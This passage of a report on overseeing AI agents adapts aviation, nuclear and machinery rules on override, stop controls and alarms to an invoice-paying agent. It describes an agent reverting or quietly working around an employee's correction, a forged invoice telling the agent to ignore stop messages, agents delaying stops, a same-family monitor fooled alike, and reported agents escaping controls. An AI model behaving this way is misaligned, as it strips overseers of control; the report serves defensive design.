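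The argument for soft limits is that the computer may be wrong, because it depends on sensors and on designers having foreseen the situation. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a different function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading. A pilot may also have good reason to exceed a limit, since damaging the airframe is better than a collision. Designers of hard limits reply that their computers compare several sensors and turn off some protections when the readings disagree, but this helps only if the computers detect the disagreement.

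The main question is whether a pilot exceeding a correct limit is more likely and more harmful than a computer enforcing a wrong one. The answer may well differ between limits. The Nagoya accident doesn't settle the question, because the first officer had an override and used it, while alpha floor worked as designed and made the situation worse. The A300 also let the pilot control the elevator while the autopilot controlled the stabiliser, a split that neither side of the dispute recommends.

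There is much more agreement about autopilots themselves. SKYbrary's *SE032*, an industry safety measure for new aircraft, calls for autopilots to yield to significant manual force. It also calls for monitoring logic that does not disconnect an autopilot while it is properly correcting a deviation.

### Nuclear safety systems

The strictest nuclear rules on override concern safety systems, which shut down a reactor or start emergency cooling, rather than the controls that run the plant day to day. The main US standard is IEEE 603, from the engineering society IEEE. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) explains that applications for new plants since May 1999 must generally meet the 1991 edition, while some older plants may follow a predecessor, IEEE 279. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*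 (2025) proposed moving to the 2018 edition.

IEEE 279 requires that nuclear plant operators be able to start each protective action manually "at the system level". An operator should therefore be able to start emergency cooling as a whole instead of working through its pumps and valves one by one. The best-known example is the manual reactor trip, which shuts the reactor down. The AEC, the NRC's predecessor, described how plants could meet the requirement.

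Once a protective action has started, it has to run to completion. The NRC tells its reviewers to check the logic diagrams for "seal-in" features that ensure this. A seal-in circuit holds a command after the signal that triggered it has gone, as a lift keeps coming after you take your finger off the button. Without it, a pressure reading that dipped back below its limit for a second could leave an emergency valve half open. An operator who thought the alarm was false could do the same by releasing a switch. IEEE 603 allows deliberate intervention, but it also requires a deliberate act to return the system to normal.

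Operators sometimes need to bypass a safety function, which means keeping it from acting. The standard has separate clauses for two kinds of bypass (IEEE, 2009, contents list). An operating bypass removes a protection that would interfere with a particular plant state, such as start-up. A maintenance bypass takes equipment out of service for testing or repair. If the plant leaves the state that justified an operating bypass, the safety system must respond automatically, for instance by removing the bypass.

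The NRC (1997) also lists a requirement for automatic indication of whether safety systems are bypassed or operable, which came out of the action plan after the Three Mile Island accident. Because the indication is automatic, the next shift should see on the panel that a channel is bypassed even if the technician who bypassed it forgot to write it down.

The two industries differ mainly because their automation serves different purposes. Completing a protective action in a reactor nearly always makes the plant safer, and an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. Raising an aircraft's nose is safe in some situations and fatal in others, so nobody could sensibly require an autopilot to finish every climb it starts.

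An AI agent can have both kinds of function. The invoice agent's payments are like the autopilot's work, and the overseer should be able to change them easily. A fraud hold on any supplier whose bank account changes is more like a reactor's protective action. The employee should be able to start the hold by hand, and a later invoice that looks ordinary should not release it. Each release should take a deliberate step, apply to one payment and show on the payment screen. If the agent can lift the hold as easily as the employee can, the company has very little protection against the forged note about a new bank account.

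### Correcting an agent while it works

The simplest way to override an agent is to send it a message. Suppose the invoice agent is halfway through a hundred invoices when the employee types, "Don't pay the packaging supplier until I've called them." The software around the model may add the message to the text the model reads before its next tool call, or hold it until the whole task is finished, by which time the agent will have paid the supplier. Even if the model reads the message before its next tool call, any call already running will finish, and the model still has to give the new instruction precedence over the old one. A stronger design would let the employee mark the supplier as held in the payment tool itself, so that the tool blocks the payment whatever the model outputs.

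A person and an agent can also edit the same record. Suppose the agent reads the supplier's file at 10:00, the employee corrects the account number at 10:02, and the agent saves the whole file at 10:03 to add a delivery date. The save restores the fraudulent number. Database engineers call this a lost update. The standard remedy is to give each record a version number and have the database refuse any save based on an old version. The agent then has to read the record again and will see the correction, but it may still decide that the employee's number is a mistake and change it back.

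That is the case most like Nagoya. The agent's instruction is to keep supplier records consistent with the latest invoices. After the employee restores the old account number, the agent finds a mismatch the next morning and changes the number back. It has followed its instruction correctly, as the autopilot did when it trimmed for a go-around. The agent may also work around the correction, for example by creating a second record for the same supplier with the new number. The record the employee is watching would then look right while payments went through the other one.

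The three terms from the cockpit can be applied to agents as follows:

| In the cockpit | For an agent | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Force threshold | The edit or command after which the agent may no longer change an item | How many deliberate corrections take effect, and how many accidental touches stop the agent |
| Transient | Changes the overseer did not ask for when control passes | The number of such changes and the time it takes to put them right |
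| Opposing trim | Later actions that restore or work around what the overseer changed | The number of such actions after a correction, across all the agent's tools |

The reasoning behind a force threshold also applies to software. Opening a supplier's record or clicking in it should not take control of it from the agent, because overseers who kept stopping the agent by accident would soon stop looking. Saving a new account number is hard to do by accident, so it should lock that field against the agent until a person releases it. Repeated small edits are the counterpart to the small, sustained push. An overseer of the recruitment agent might soften the wording of one rejection email after another without giving the agent a general instruction. No single edit would count as an override, but after five or six similar ones the interface could offer to change the template. This prompt would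 serve as the "bark" before the overseer looks away and the next two hundred emails go out in the old wording.

Transients are easier to judge if the developer decides in advance what the overseer should be able to cope with. If the employee removes one supplier from the payment run and the other 99 invoices are still paid, the disturbance is minor. If the same action cancels the batch and leaves 60 invoices marked as paid when the bank never received the payments, the employee has to spend an afternoon checking. The FAA treats override as normal, and by analogy the developer should allow only the first kind of disturbance in everyday use. Instructions telling the employee to pause the agent first would be a poor excuse for the second kind.

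Opposing trim is probably the hardest of the three to prevent. An engineer knows where to look for it in an aircraft, which has one stabiliser, but an agent with access to email, a database and a bank could undo a correction through any of them without the overseer feeling any resistance. A developer can at least keep each correction as a rule that the tools enforce, and show the overseer any attempted action that conflicts with it. For the packaging supplier, that would mean blocking payments to the disputed account number under any supplier name, not just locking the record the employee edited.

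## Interrupt: stopping an agent in a safe state

The overseer needs to stop an agent if it keeps undoing corrections or if the overseer can no longer tell what it is doing. A pilot can switch off an autopilot with one press, but the aircraft is still in the air and the pilot has to fly it. Stopping an agent also leaves things in motion, because a bank may already have an instruction and another program may be about to send the next one. The stop control has to work when the overseer uses it and leave the task in a safe state.

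### The button on the control wheel

Section 25.1329 in the eCFR requires each pilot to have quick disengagement controls for the autopilot and automatic thrust. The autopilot controls must be on both control wheels or their equivalent, and the automatic thrust controls must be on the thrust levers. Each pilot must be able to reach these controls while operating the wheel and the levers.

The FAA circular says a pilot should be able to find the autopilot's button without looking and press it from a normal flying position without changing grip or nudging the wheel. The design should also minimise accidental presses and interference from nearby switches, such as those for the radio or trim. Designers should consider a pilot who is holding the wheel far over or against a heavy force and may need the other hand for the button. A pilot struggling against an autopilot may well be in that position.

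Some aircraft need a second way to disengage the autopilot, depending on the manufacturer's safety assessment. It should be independent of the first, readily accessible to each pilot and reliable. The manufacturer should also consider latent failures, which go unnoticed until someone needs the control. The FAA has accepted turning the engagement switch off, using a bar on the mode panel, and pressing the trim switch on the wheel, although at Nagoya the trim switch had no effect while the autopilot was on. The FAA does not accept circuit breakers, probably because a pilot would have to find the right one in an emergency and might cut power to other equipment.

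Once the autopilot is off, a pilot has to take control immediately. The rule therefore requires a visual and an audible warning that is timely and distinct from all other cockpit warnings, whether a pilot disengaged the autopilot or it disengaged itself. The sound should last long enough for the crew to recognise it, but not so long that it interferes with their communication. A pilot can silence it by pressing the disengagement button. For automatic thrust, the rule requires only a caution, a less urgent alert.

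The manufacturer must also assess what happens if the pilot presses the button and the autopilot stays on. Under the FAA's circular, the assessment should cover failures during an approach in particular, including whether the pilot could feasibly use the second means of disengaging the autopilot then. If the manufacturer concludes that pilots could land by hand with the autopilot still engaged, it should demonstrate this in a flight test.

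Most of this applies to the invoice agent. The stop control should appear on every screen where the employee watches the agent, well away from the "approve" button, and the employee should be able to use it with a single action. If it first opens a box asking for a reason, the agent keeps paying suppliers while the employee types. The warning matters too, because the agent can stop by itself. If its login expires halfway through a run, it leaves the same unfinished work as if the employee had stopped it, but nobody knows unless the interface shows it.

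### Shutting down a reactor by hand

In a nuclear control room, the manual trip inserts control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a single command for this and other protective actions because an operator switching components individually would leave out other things the automatic system does, such as starting supporting equipment and carrying out steps in the right order. An employee who has to cancel an agent's queue, close its bank session and look for its scheduled jobs separately could likewise miss a step or do them in the wrong order.

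The AEC also wanted the manual and automatic routes to share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final devices that trigger the action and the equipment they move. It said no single failure should block both routes. A later draft, NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), applies this to digital systems. It recommends connecting the manual controls downstream of the digital safety system's outputs, so that the operator's command bypasses the computer. NRC's *Final Regulatory Guide* (2010) announced the final version, Revision 1 of Regulatory Guide 1.62.

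This separation is meant to prevent common-cause failure, in which several systems, usually identical ones, fail together because of a shared defect. Plants have redundant safety channels so that one can fail without disabling the protection, but if all the channels run the same software, one design error can disable them all at once. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), or Branch Technical Position 7-19, says that testing generally cannot rule this out, because digital systems have too many ways to fail unless they are fairly simple.

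NRC policy therefore calls for manual controls in the main control room that are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital system. They cover critical safety functions, which in today's light-water reactors include controlling the chain reaction and removing heat from the core. The operators' displays must be independent too. Otherwise, a fault that disabled the automatic protection could also make a display show normal pressure, and the operator would have no reason to use the manual switch. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* describes digital systems as generally reliable but warns that their degradation or failure can affect operators' performance and therefore plant safety.

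These backup controls need to differ enough from the system they back up, and operators need to be able to use them, but the controls do not have to be hardwired or meet the highest equipment grade. NRC reviewers check whether the manual actions are feasible and reliable, whether plant procedures describe them and whether operators have trained for them. A plant may propose another approach if it is equally safe.

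Nuclear fuel continues to give off heat after a trip stops the chain reaction, so the reactor stays in a safe state only as long as something cools it. IEEE 603 therefore requires controls for keeping the plant safe after the protective actions are complete.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory machines raise a similar problem, since cutting the power can leave a heavy part moving or drop a load. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, distinguishes three stop categories by what happens to the power supplied to the actuators, the parts that move the machine. As the manufacturer Schneider Electric words it, a category 0 stop removes this power immediately and is therefore uncontrolled. A category 1 stop is controlled, keeping the power on to bring the machine to rest and then removing it. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on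 afterwards. With a saw, category 0 lets the blade spin down by itself, while category 1 brakes it with the motor before removing the power. A category 2 stop lets a robot arm keep holding a part in position.

Emergency stops have their own standard, ISO 13850, and must be category 0 or 1. The 2006 edition, *Safety of machinery*, requires a stop that a person can trigger at any time with a single action and that overrides every other function. No start command may take effect until someone has reset the stop by hand.

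The emergency stop must also avoid creating new hazards, and it must finish without further human intervention. This can require a predetermined shutdown sequence, and some parts may need to stay powered. For example, a magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place, could release it while spinning if the power failed. The designer has to work this out in advance, because the operator should not have to consider it before pressing the button.

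According to the standard, emergency stops are no substitute for other safeguards. The invoice agent therefore still needs a spending limit. Under the standard, designers should also avoid confusion between active and inactive stop devices, which can arise when a portable control can be unplugged. A stop button in a browser tab can cause the same confusion when the tab loses its connection to the agent.

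In an agent, the tools that pay, send email and edit records correspond to the machine's actuators, and the model is more like its controller. The actuators' power supply corresponds to the agent's credentials, which are the passwords and access tokens that banks, email providers and other services accept. If the company shuts down the model but leaves its bank token valid, any other program that holds the token can still make payments. Even a category 0 stop therefore has to revoke the credentials or block the tools.

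### Stopped at invoice 17 of 40

At 14:32 the invoice agent has paid and recorded the first 16 of 40 invoices. It has submitted a transfer for invoice 17, but the bank has not yet confirmed it, and the accounts system still lists the invoice as unpaid. The employee notices that several suppliers have changed banks since yesterday and presses stop.

At that moment, the model has three more tool calls waiting in a queue: an email telling supplier 17 that the money is coming, an update to supplier 18's account number, and the payment of invoice 18. The main agent has started a sub-agent, which is checking invoices 21 to 38 and can edit supplier records. A scheduled job will pay invoices 39 and 40, which are in dollars, at 17:00. The bank token is valid until midnight. The agent has saved a new account number for supplier 17, but not the note explaining where the number came from.

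| At the moment of the stop | Category 0: revoke credentials at once | Category 1: shut down in order, then revoke | Category 2: pause and keep credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer for invoice 17 | The bank may pay it while the accounts system still lists it as unpaid | The software waits for the bank's answer and records it | The software records the bank's answer |
| Three queued calls | They cannot run now, but may run after a restart | The software deletes them | They run when the agent resumes |
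| Sub-agent | It cannot edit records unless it has credentials of its own | The software ends it and lists its changes | It carries on unless the pause covers it |
| Job at 17:00 | It fails, unless it has its own credentials | The software cancels it | It pays both invoices unless the pause covers it |
| Bank token | Invalid immediately | Invalid after the shutdown | Valid until midnight |
| Record for supplier 17 | It has the new number without the note | The software restores the old number | It has the new number without the note |

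The main danger with category 0 is a double payment. When the agent restarts, it finds invoice 17 marked unpaid and sends the money again. Developers can prevent this by giving each transfer a unique reference, so that the bank's system recognises the second instruction as a repeat. A category 0 stop also closes the software's connection to the bank, so the employee needs separate access to check on the first transfer.

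A category 1 stop leaves less to clean up but takes longer. If the software waits for the bank without a time limit, the run may never stop. The developer could set a limit of sixty seconds. If the bank hasn't replied by then, the software revokes the credentials and marks the status of invoice 17 as unknown. During that minute, the software should permit only the calls needed to shut the run down.

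Category 2 is the most convenient if the employee just wants to check one supplier and carry on. It is a poor choice if the employee suspects fraud, because pausing only the main agent lets two more payments go out at 17:00.

The employee shouldn't have to choose between these categories while payments are going out. One button could immediately block new payments and then start the orderly shutdown. Similarly, a machine's motor can lose power while its chuck keeps its grip.

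### A safe state for this task

A developer can define a safe state fairly precisely for a single task, even though Article 14 does not. The stopped invoice run is in a safe state if:

- the agent, its sub-agents and its scheduled jobs cannot pay, send or change anything until a person restarts them;
- the company has a list of which invoices are paid, unpaid or unknown, and someone is asking the bank about the unknown ones;
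- colleagues who pay invoices by hand cannot use a new account number that nobody has verified;
- someone knows when the next payment is due and will deal with it.

Engineers could test this by stopping practice runs at random moments and counting how often one of these conditions fails. Stopping the agent only between invoices would miss most of the failures.

The last condition is needed because a safe state can expire. If invoice 23 is due today, the company can leave the run stopped for the afternoon but may owe a late fee tomorrow. The deadline would matter much more if the agent were paying wages.

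Stopping an agent is sometimes risky. Suppose an agent is replacing a company's firewall rules and has deleted the old ones but not yet written the new ones. Stopping it immediately would leave the network open. If the invoice agent is recalling a fraudulent payment, stopping it gives the thief more time to empty the account. The machinery standard allows for such cases because, according to ISO, its requirements do not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

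The best remedy is to make a risky step all-or-nothing, so that a stop cannot leave it half done. Database transactions do this by applying either all of a group of changes or none of them. An agent updating a firewall could prepare the new rules separately and switch to them in one operation. This does not work for a payment that has gone to another company's bank or an email that someone has read. In those cases, the stop may have to wait until the step is finished, or a person has to be ready to take over.

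If agents are allowed to finish a protected step before stopping, a malfunctioning agent could delay the stop by starting one protected step after another. The developer should therefore fix the list of protected steps in advance, prevent the model from adding to it, give each step a time limit, and have ordinary software carry out the steps.

### Keeping the agent out of the stop path

Like any other typed correction, "stop" works only if the model reads it in time and acts on it. The model may not do so if, for example, a forged invoice contains text telling it to ignore such messages, or if the software has frozen. A company also cannot count on an agent to stay within its controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI agents escaped their controls and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face.

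The nuclear guidance suggests putting the stop downstream of the model instead, which here would mean between the agent's software and the bank, in a separate service that the agent cannot change. As a second way to stop the agent, the employee could have the bank suspend its access, using a login or phone number that does not depend on the company's software. Switching off the server might stop the main agent, but it has the drawbacks of a circuit breaker. Few employees would know which server to switch off, and the sub-agent and the job at 17:00 may be running elsewhere.

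The employee also needs a record of what happened that is independent of the agent, since the agent's own log might list invoice 17 as unpaid when the bank has sent the money. The bank's list of transactions would show whether the invoice was paid.

Many companies will want a second AI model to watch the first and stop it if necessary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of 30 widely used agents relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A forged invoice that fools an agent might also fool a watcher from the same family. This would be a common-cause failure in the NRC's sense, although developers would have to measure how often models from one family fail together. Under the nuclear approach, the designer would have to show that the two are unlikely to fail together before relying on the watcher as a backup.

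Axios reports that OpenAI changed its procedure after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff if an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. An advantage of this rule is that staff must pause the activity if they are still unsure. But an agent could finish its task before the 30 minutes are up. If the invoice agent makes four five-second tool calls per invoice, it finishes all 40 invoices in about 13 minutes.

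The NRC draft also uses 30 minutes, as the time operators should normally have to analyse a problem and respond by hand. Designers use that figure to decide which protective actions to leave to people, and automatic systems can handle those needed sooner. OpenAI says it is aiming for something similar, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. Under the NRC guidance, reviewers also consider faults that trigger a safety function when nothing is wrong. An automatic stop can come at any point in the run, including the seconds when the bank has the transfer but the accounts system does not yet show it, so an orderly shutdown sequence is even more necessary.

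### Stop functions in products

The best available survey, by Staufer and colleagues, covered 30 agents as of 31 December 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others ran autonomously without any documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The remaining six fall into neither group.

Some documented controls are crude. On business platforms that run many agents, the only option is sometimes to stop all of them or withdraw the deployment. An employee who suspects one forged invoice would then also have to stop the agents that answer customers, and might hesitate. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene or steer the agent once a task had started.

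A stop button is also of little use when nobody is there to press it. Six business platforms in the index run agents that start automatically, for instance when an email arrives, and work without human involvement. IBM watsonx and n8n are among these six and also among the four without a documented stop. The cockpit rule can put the control under the pilot's thumb because a pilot is sitting there. For an agent that starts at three in the morning, the company would need an automatic stop or an alarm that reaches someone who can stop it remotely.

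The figures describe what companies had published about their products and, in some cases, told the researchers, who did not test the agents' behaviour. A product in the group of four might have a stop function that its maker never documented, and a documented stop function might not work when the software freezes. Only 23% of the companies responded when asked to correct their entries, and four of the 30 agents' entries drew substantive comments. The products may also have changed since then.

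The index records 45 items of information about each agent, one of which covers emergency stops and shutdown. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it records that the user can pause or stop at any time, which is better than many products offer. But the entry is too short to cover what happens to a command that is already running, or whether the credentials remain valid after the stop. A company that wants to use an agent for its invoices would have to test this itself by stopping a trial run just after a transfer has gone out and comparing its own records with the bank's.

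## Alarms: what deserves a person's attention and how it is shown

An overseer can use a stop button only after noticing a reason to press it. The employee who oversees the invoice agent has other work to do, and most of what the agent does needs no attention. The company has to decide which events should interrupt the employee, how urgently, and what the screen should show. The alert-triggered measures in the European draft standard depend on the same decisions.

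### What counts as an alarm

The reactor designer GE Vernova defines an alarm as a visible or audible indication of an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The aviation definition is slightly wider. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) says an abnormal condition should cause an alert (aviation's word for an alarm) only if the crew needs to know about it to decide what to do, even if they decide to do nothing. The crew may not need to know that one of several sensors has failed, but they do need to know if the only sensor has. For an AI agent, the test would be whether a person must know about an abnormal condition and may have to act on it.

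A status display shows the current state of the work, such as "23 of 40 invoices paid", and requires no response. O'Hara and colleagues generally advise against putting status messages on the alarm display, because they give operators more to read and evaluate. A log entry records an event for anyone who later needs to reconstruct what happened.

An approval prompt is a question the agent may ask when nothing is wrong. It resembles a communication message in aviation, such as one arriving by data link, which the FAA traditionally does not count as an alert. If the employee ignores an approval prompt, the €18,400 stays in the company's account, while ignoring an alarm lets the problem continue. If both appear in the same box with the same "OK" button, the employee may approve a payment while trying to dismiss an alarm.

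### The cockpit rule

The alerting rule for transport-category aeroplanes, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, took effect on 3 January 2011. It replaced a 1977 text that prescribed coloured lights. The rule sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know and respond:

| Category | Awareness | Response | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red |
| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow |
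| Advisory | Required, but not immediately | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

These categories are based on urgency rather than cost, so a €2,000 payment that will go out in five minutes may deserve a warning, while a €200,000 mistake that cannot get worse before Friday does not.

Where necessary, designers must also rank alerts within the warning and caution categories. The Department of Transportation's *Alert Functional Elements (Warnings, Cautions, and Advisories; Messages, & Annunciations)* (2013) reproduces a ranked list of 23 terrain, windshear and related alerts and callouts. A windshear warning comes first and a windshear caution last, but the order does not strictly follow the categories. The callout for V1, the speed beyond which pilots normally continue a take-off, counts as routine information but ranks fifth, just above an engine-failure warning, presumably because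 a late callout is useless.

The FAA requires cockpit warnings and cautions to attract attention through at least two of sight, hearing and touch. A typical warning combines a light in front of each pilot, a text message and a tone. Cessna objected that not every caution needed this. The FAA kept the requirement because the crew must notice cautions immediately too, as it explained in *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the notice that introduced the rule. An advisory normally needs only a message where the crew checks from time to time.

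Cockpit alarms use speech, such as "pull up", when the pilot has no time to look for a message. The circular advises against starting a spoken message with "don't", because a pilot who misses that word would hear the opposite instruction.

The FAA requires every alert to give the flight crew the information they need to identify the condition and determine the appropriate action, if any. The Air Line Pilots Association and Boeing wanted the rule to say that an alert should "help" the crew do this, but the FAA rejected that wording because it would weaken the requirement. Alerts must also remain easy to detect and understand when several appear together.

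Once pilots notice a warning or caution, they must be able to acknowledge it and suppress its attention-getting cues, typically by pressing a lit switch. Pilots cannot cancel cues that must be continuous, such as a stall warning, while the condition lasts. After a pilot cancels a cue, the system should rearm it for the next fault.

An alert caused by a fault in the alerting system itself should be harder to suppress. If a failed sensor sets off a horn that interferes with safe flying, the crew must have a way to silence it, but the control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could operate it accidentally or by "habitual reflexive action". Otherwise, a pilot who had silenced ten false alarms might silence a real one without thinking. A "clear and unmistakable" indication must then show that the alert is suppressed, so that the crew doesn't take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.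 When Airbus and Embraer asked which part of the alert could be suppressed, the FAA answered that only the attention-getting part could be. Pulling a circuit breaker is not an acceptable primary method of suppression.

Designers can also inhibit an alert, which prevents it from appearing. This is appropriate when the alert would be unnecessary, or when responding to it would be dangerous in that phase of flight. Pilots may inhibit an alert by hand for an operation the system does not recognise, such as landing with an unusual flap setting. The cockpit should show the inhibition for as long as it lasts.

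The display must remove an alert when the condition that caused it ends. Airbus wanted exceptions for cases where the system lacks the data to determine whether the condition has ended. The FAA refused, and said that if an alert persists for this reason, the pilot should usually assume that the condition persists too.

The rule also limits red, amber and yellow elsewhere on the flight deck, to keep pilots from becoming desensitised to them. Weather radar may use these colours because pilots need them there, but marketing is typically not a good enough reason to use them. The FAA originally proposed banning amber and yellow for advisories, but dropped that proposal after Boeing and Airbus objected that no known accident or incident had resulted from crews confusing advisories with cautions. The concern about desensitisation would also count against a red badge for unread messages on the invoice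 agent's screen.

### The nuclear guidance

NUREG-0700 covers more of the alarm system, from the choice of alarms to the layout of the buttons. For Revision 4 (January 2026), O'Hara and colleagues list general edits for readability but no specific update to section 4, on alarms, so the details here come from Revision 3 (2020).

O'Hara and colleagues give six reasons for choosing an alarm, including monitoring critical safety functions, preventing hazards to personnel, and marking the points where an emergency procedure calls for a decision. The goal is a "darkboard", where no alarm is lit when the plant is at full power and in its usual configuration.

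Each alarm needs a setpoint, the value at which it starts. The setpoint should leave operators enough time to act, but if it is too close to normal values, harmless fluctuations will trigger the alarm. Designers can instead base the alarm on the rate of change or on when the value is likely to cross its limit. For an agent with a daily spending limit of €50,000, an alarm at €45,000 might come too late on a busy morning. An alarm based on the spending rate could start at €20,000 if the agent were on course to reach the limit by noon.

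Software then processes the signals in two stages. The first stage checks whether the condition is real, for instance by comparing related sensors or waiting to see whether a reading lasts. The second decides whether the condition matters now. Low pressure, for example, may be normal during start-up but abnormal at full power. When a pump stops, the system may show the alarm for the pump but not the alarms that follow from it. Software can also create an alarm when something expected does not happen, such as control rods failing to reach their final position in time after a reactor trip. Such alarms can reveal what a busy operator would miss, but they also add more messages.

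The guidance distinguishes filtered alarms, which operators cannot retrieve, from suppressed alarms, which stay off the main display but remain available on request. Designers should filter only alarms with no current operational significance, such as a low-pressure alarm at a pump that is out of service. They should suppress alarms that are redundant or less important, because operators may need them to confirm a diagnosis, although finding them takes extra work. Designers can also leave every alarm on display and mark the less important ones as low priority, but operators then have to sort through them by eye.

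The FAA uses "suppress" to mean silencing the cues of an alert already on display. Its term "inhibit" is closer to the nuclear meanings. A company that buys an agent with "alarm suppression" should therefore ask whether the software hides the alarm, silences it or deletes it.

Priority should reflect urgency and the threat to plant safety. It can be fixed in advance or change with events, in which case an alarm that has high priority on an ordinary day may have lower priority in an emergency. Operators should never have to scroll to see a high-priority alarm. The most important alarms may deserve tiles in fixed positions, because people can scan them quickly and learn to recognise patterns. A message list can hold more detail but is slower to scan. Each message should show the source, time, priority and current value, and give access to the setpoint, immediate actions and response procedure.

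Operators control the alarms with four functions, each of which should have its own control:

- Silence stops the sound. It should work from any set of alarm controls in the main operating area from which the operator can see the alarm.
- Acknowledge changes the alarm's appearance, for example from flashing to steady. It should work only where the operator can read the message.
- Reset returns the alarm to its normal state after the condition has ended. It can be automatic unless operators need to know explicitly that the condition is over.
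- Test checks the lights, sounds and processing logic. Plants normally run simple tests once a shift.

With separate controls for silencing alarms and marking messages as read, an operator can silence a dozen alarms during an emergency without marking a dozen messages as read. A "dismiss all" button on an agent's screen would combine the two actions. The guidance also covers people who work around the controls. On some panels, an operator can hold a button down by wedging an object into the ring around it. Designers should prevent this and minimise operators' desire to do it.

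Operators should find out promptly when the alarm system itself fails, because a panel with no lit alarms looks the same whether the plant is running well or the alarms have lost power.

### Ten events from the invoice agent

The aviation categories can be applied to the invoice agent as follows, assuming that the employee is at work and can hold individual payments.

| Event | Category | Reason |
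|---|---|---|
| A payment to an account number that nobody has verified will leave in ten minutes | Warning | The employee can still block the payment but may be unable to recover it later |
| Tool calls continue after the employee presses stop | Warning | The stop has failed, and the employee must ask the bank to suspend access |
| The agent changes a supplier's account number, and the next payment leaves at 16:00 | Caution | The employee must know now to have time to phone the supplier |
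| The agent's bank login expires halfway through a run | Caution | The agent has stopped, but someone must check the unfinished transfer |
| The payment tool blocks the agent's attempt to undo a correction | Caution | The block has worked, but the agent may try another route |
| The agent sets aside an invoice that has no purchase order and is due in 12 days | Advisory | The employee may have to ask a colleague about it this week |
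| An invoice matches its order but is 30% higher than usual | Advisory | The price may be right, but the employee may want to check |
| The agent pays a matching invoice to a known account | Log only | This is normal work |
| The bank fails to answer once, and a retry with the same payment reference succeeds | Log only | The problem is over and nobody has to act |
| The employee removes an invoice from the run | Log only | The employee already knows |

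The expired bank login is only a caution, unlike an autopilot disengagement, because suppliers can usually wait an hour to be paid. If the agent were paying wages due that afternoon, the same event could be a warning.

An alarm's category can also change with time. The altered account number is a caution in the morning, but it becomes a warning if nobody has checked it by 15:50. The warning should replace the caution, because two messages about one supplier would look like two problems.

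Several cautions together can also require a different response from any one of them alone. In the FAA circular's example, the procedure for losing two hydraulic systems differs from the procedure for losing one, so the display should replace the separate messages with a single "collector message". Similarly, the employee phones a supplier that changes banks, but if three suppliers do so in a morning, the company's mailbox may be compromised, and the employee should stop the run before phoning anyone. Three separate cautions would lead the employee to make three phone calls while the agent kept paying.

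A useful caution for the packaging supplier might read "Account number changed: €18,400 leaves at 16:00". Below it, the employee would see the old and new account numbers, the email that prompted the change and a button to hold this payment. The message should also show the supplier's phone number from the signed contract, because a fraudster may have put a different one in the email.

### Uncertainty, surprises and a second model

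An agent may report that it is unsure, for instance about whether a note from a supplier is genuine. In the nuclear guidance, O'Hara and colleagues recommend that automation warn people about conditions in which it may not perform reliably. They also recommend that computerised decision aids show how certain they are, for example on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), and explain why. But the guidance expects these aids to list the rules behind each conclusion, and a language model has no such list. If the model reports that it is "90% sure", it does so after reading the note, so a forged note may have raised that figure.

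The interface should therefore let the agent's low confidence raise an alarm, but never let its high confidence cancel or downgrade one. The alarm's category should depend on what the agent is unsure about. Doubt about a new account number deserves at least a caution and a hold on the payment. Doubt about which department should bear the cost of cardboard boxes can wait in a list, in line with the guidance that messages from automation should not interrupt people unnecessarily.

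A deviation that nobody defined in advance is harder to set an alarm for, because it has no setpoint, category or response procedure. Designers can partly address this by defining what is normal. The guidance recommends notifying operators of unexpected alarms and suggests considering a notice when expected alarms do not occur. If the agent usually pays 30 to 50 invoices by noon, the software could raise an alarm when it has paid none or 200. The guidance also allows operators to define temporary alarms, as long as they look different from the built-in ones and do not interfere with them. The employee might set one for a month on a supplier whose invoices have been odd.

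Software that detects unusual behaviour can measure how rare an event is, but not how urgent. A message such as "unusual activity" would fail the FAA's test because it doesn't identify the condition or the action to take. A better message would be "The agent opened 14 supplier records in an hour; it usually opens two", because the employee can look at the records. An advisory is a reasonable default for such deviations, but the software should use a higher category if the agent is about to do something irreversible. A short general procedure could tell the employee to pause the run and compare it with the bank's list.

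When a second AI model watches the agent, its alarms depend on its judgement of text, so it may raise false alarms or miss real problems. Control room operators should be able to inspect the inputs behind a processed alarm when they doubt it. Likewise, the employee should see the tool call and the changed record, taken directly from the accounts system, as well as the second model's summary. Ordinary software should assign the alarm's category from a fixed table, so that a dramatic description cannot turn an advisory into a warning.

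The watching model also needs testing, because a lack of alarms could mean that it has stopped working. The FAA circular advises manufacturers to assess whether one failure could disable both a function and the alert for it. If the agent and the watching model run on the same server, a single crash could stop both in the middle of a transfer without an alarm. A separate program could send the watching model a harmless test case at regular intervals and alert the employee if the model does not respond.

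Neither model should be able to clear the alarm. The agent might plausibly explain the new account number, and the watcher might accept the explanation, although nothing about the account has changed. Under the cockpit rule, an alert ends when its condition ends. Here, it ends when the accounts system shows the old number again, or when the employee has phoned the supplier and recorded that the new number is genuine.

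## False alarms and alarm floods

An alarm can follow every rule on wording, colour and urgency and still be false. For example, a monitoring model that reads suppliers' notes will sometimes flag an honest note. The share of its alarms that are real depends on both the model's accuracy and how often the agent does harm. People tend to underestimate the effect of how rare harm is.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

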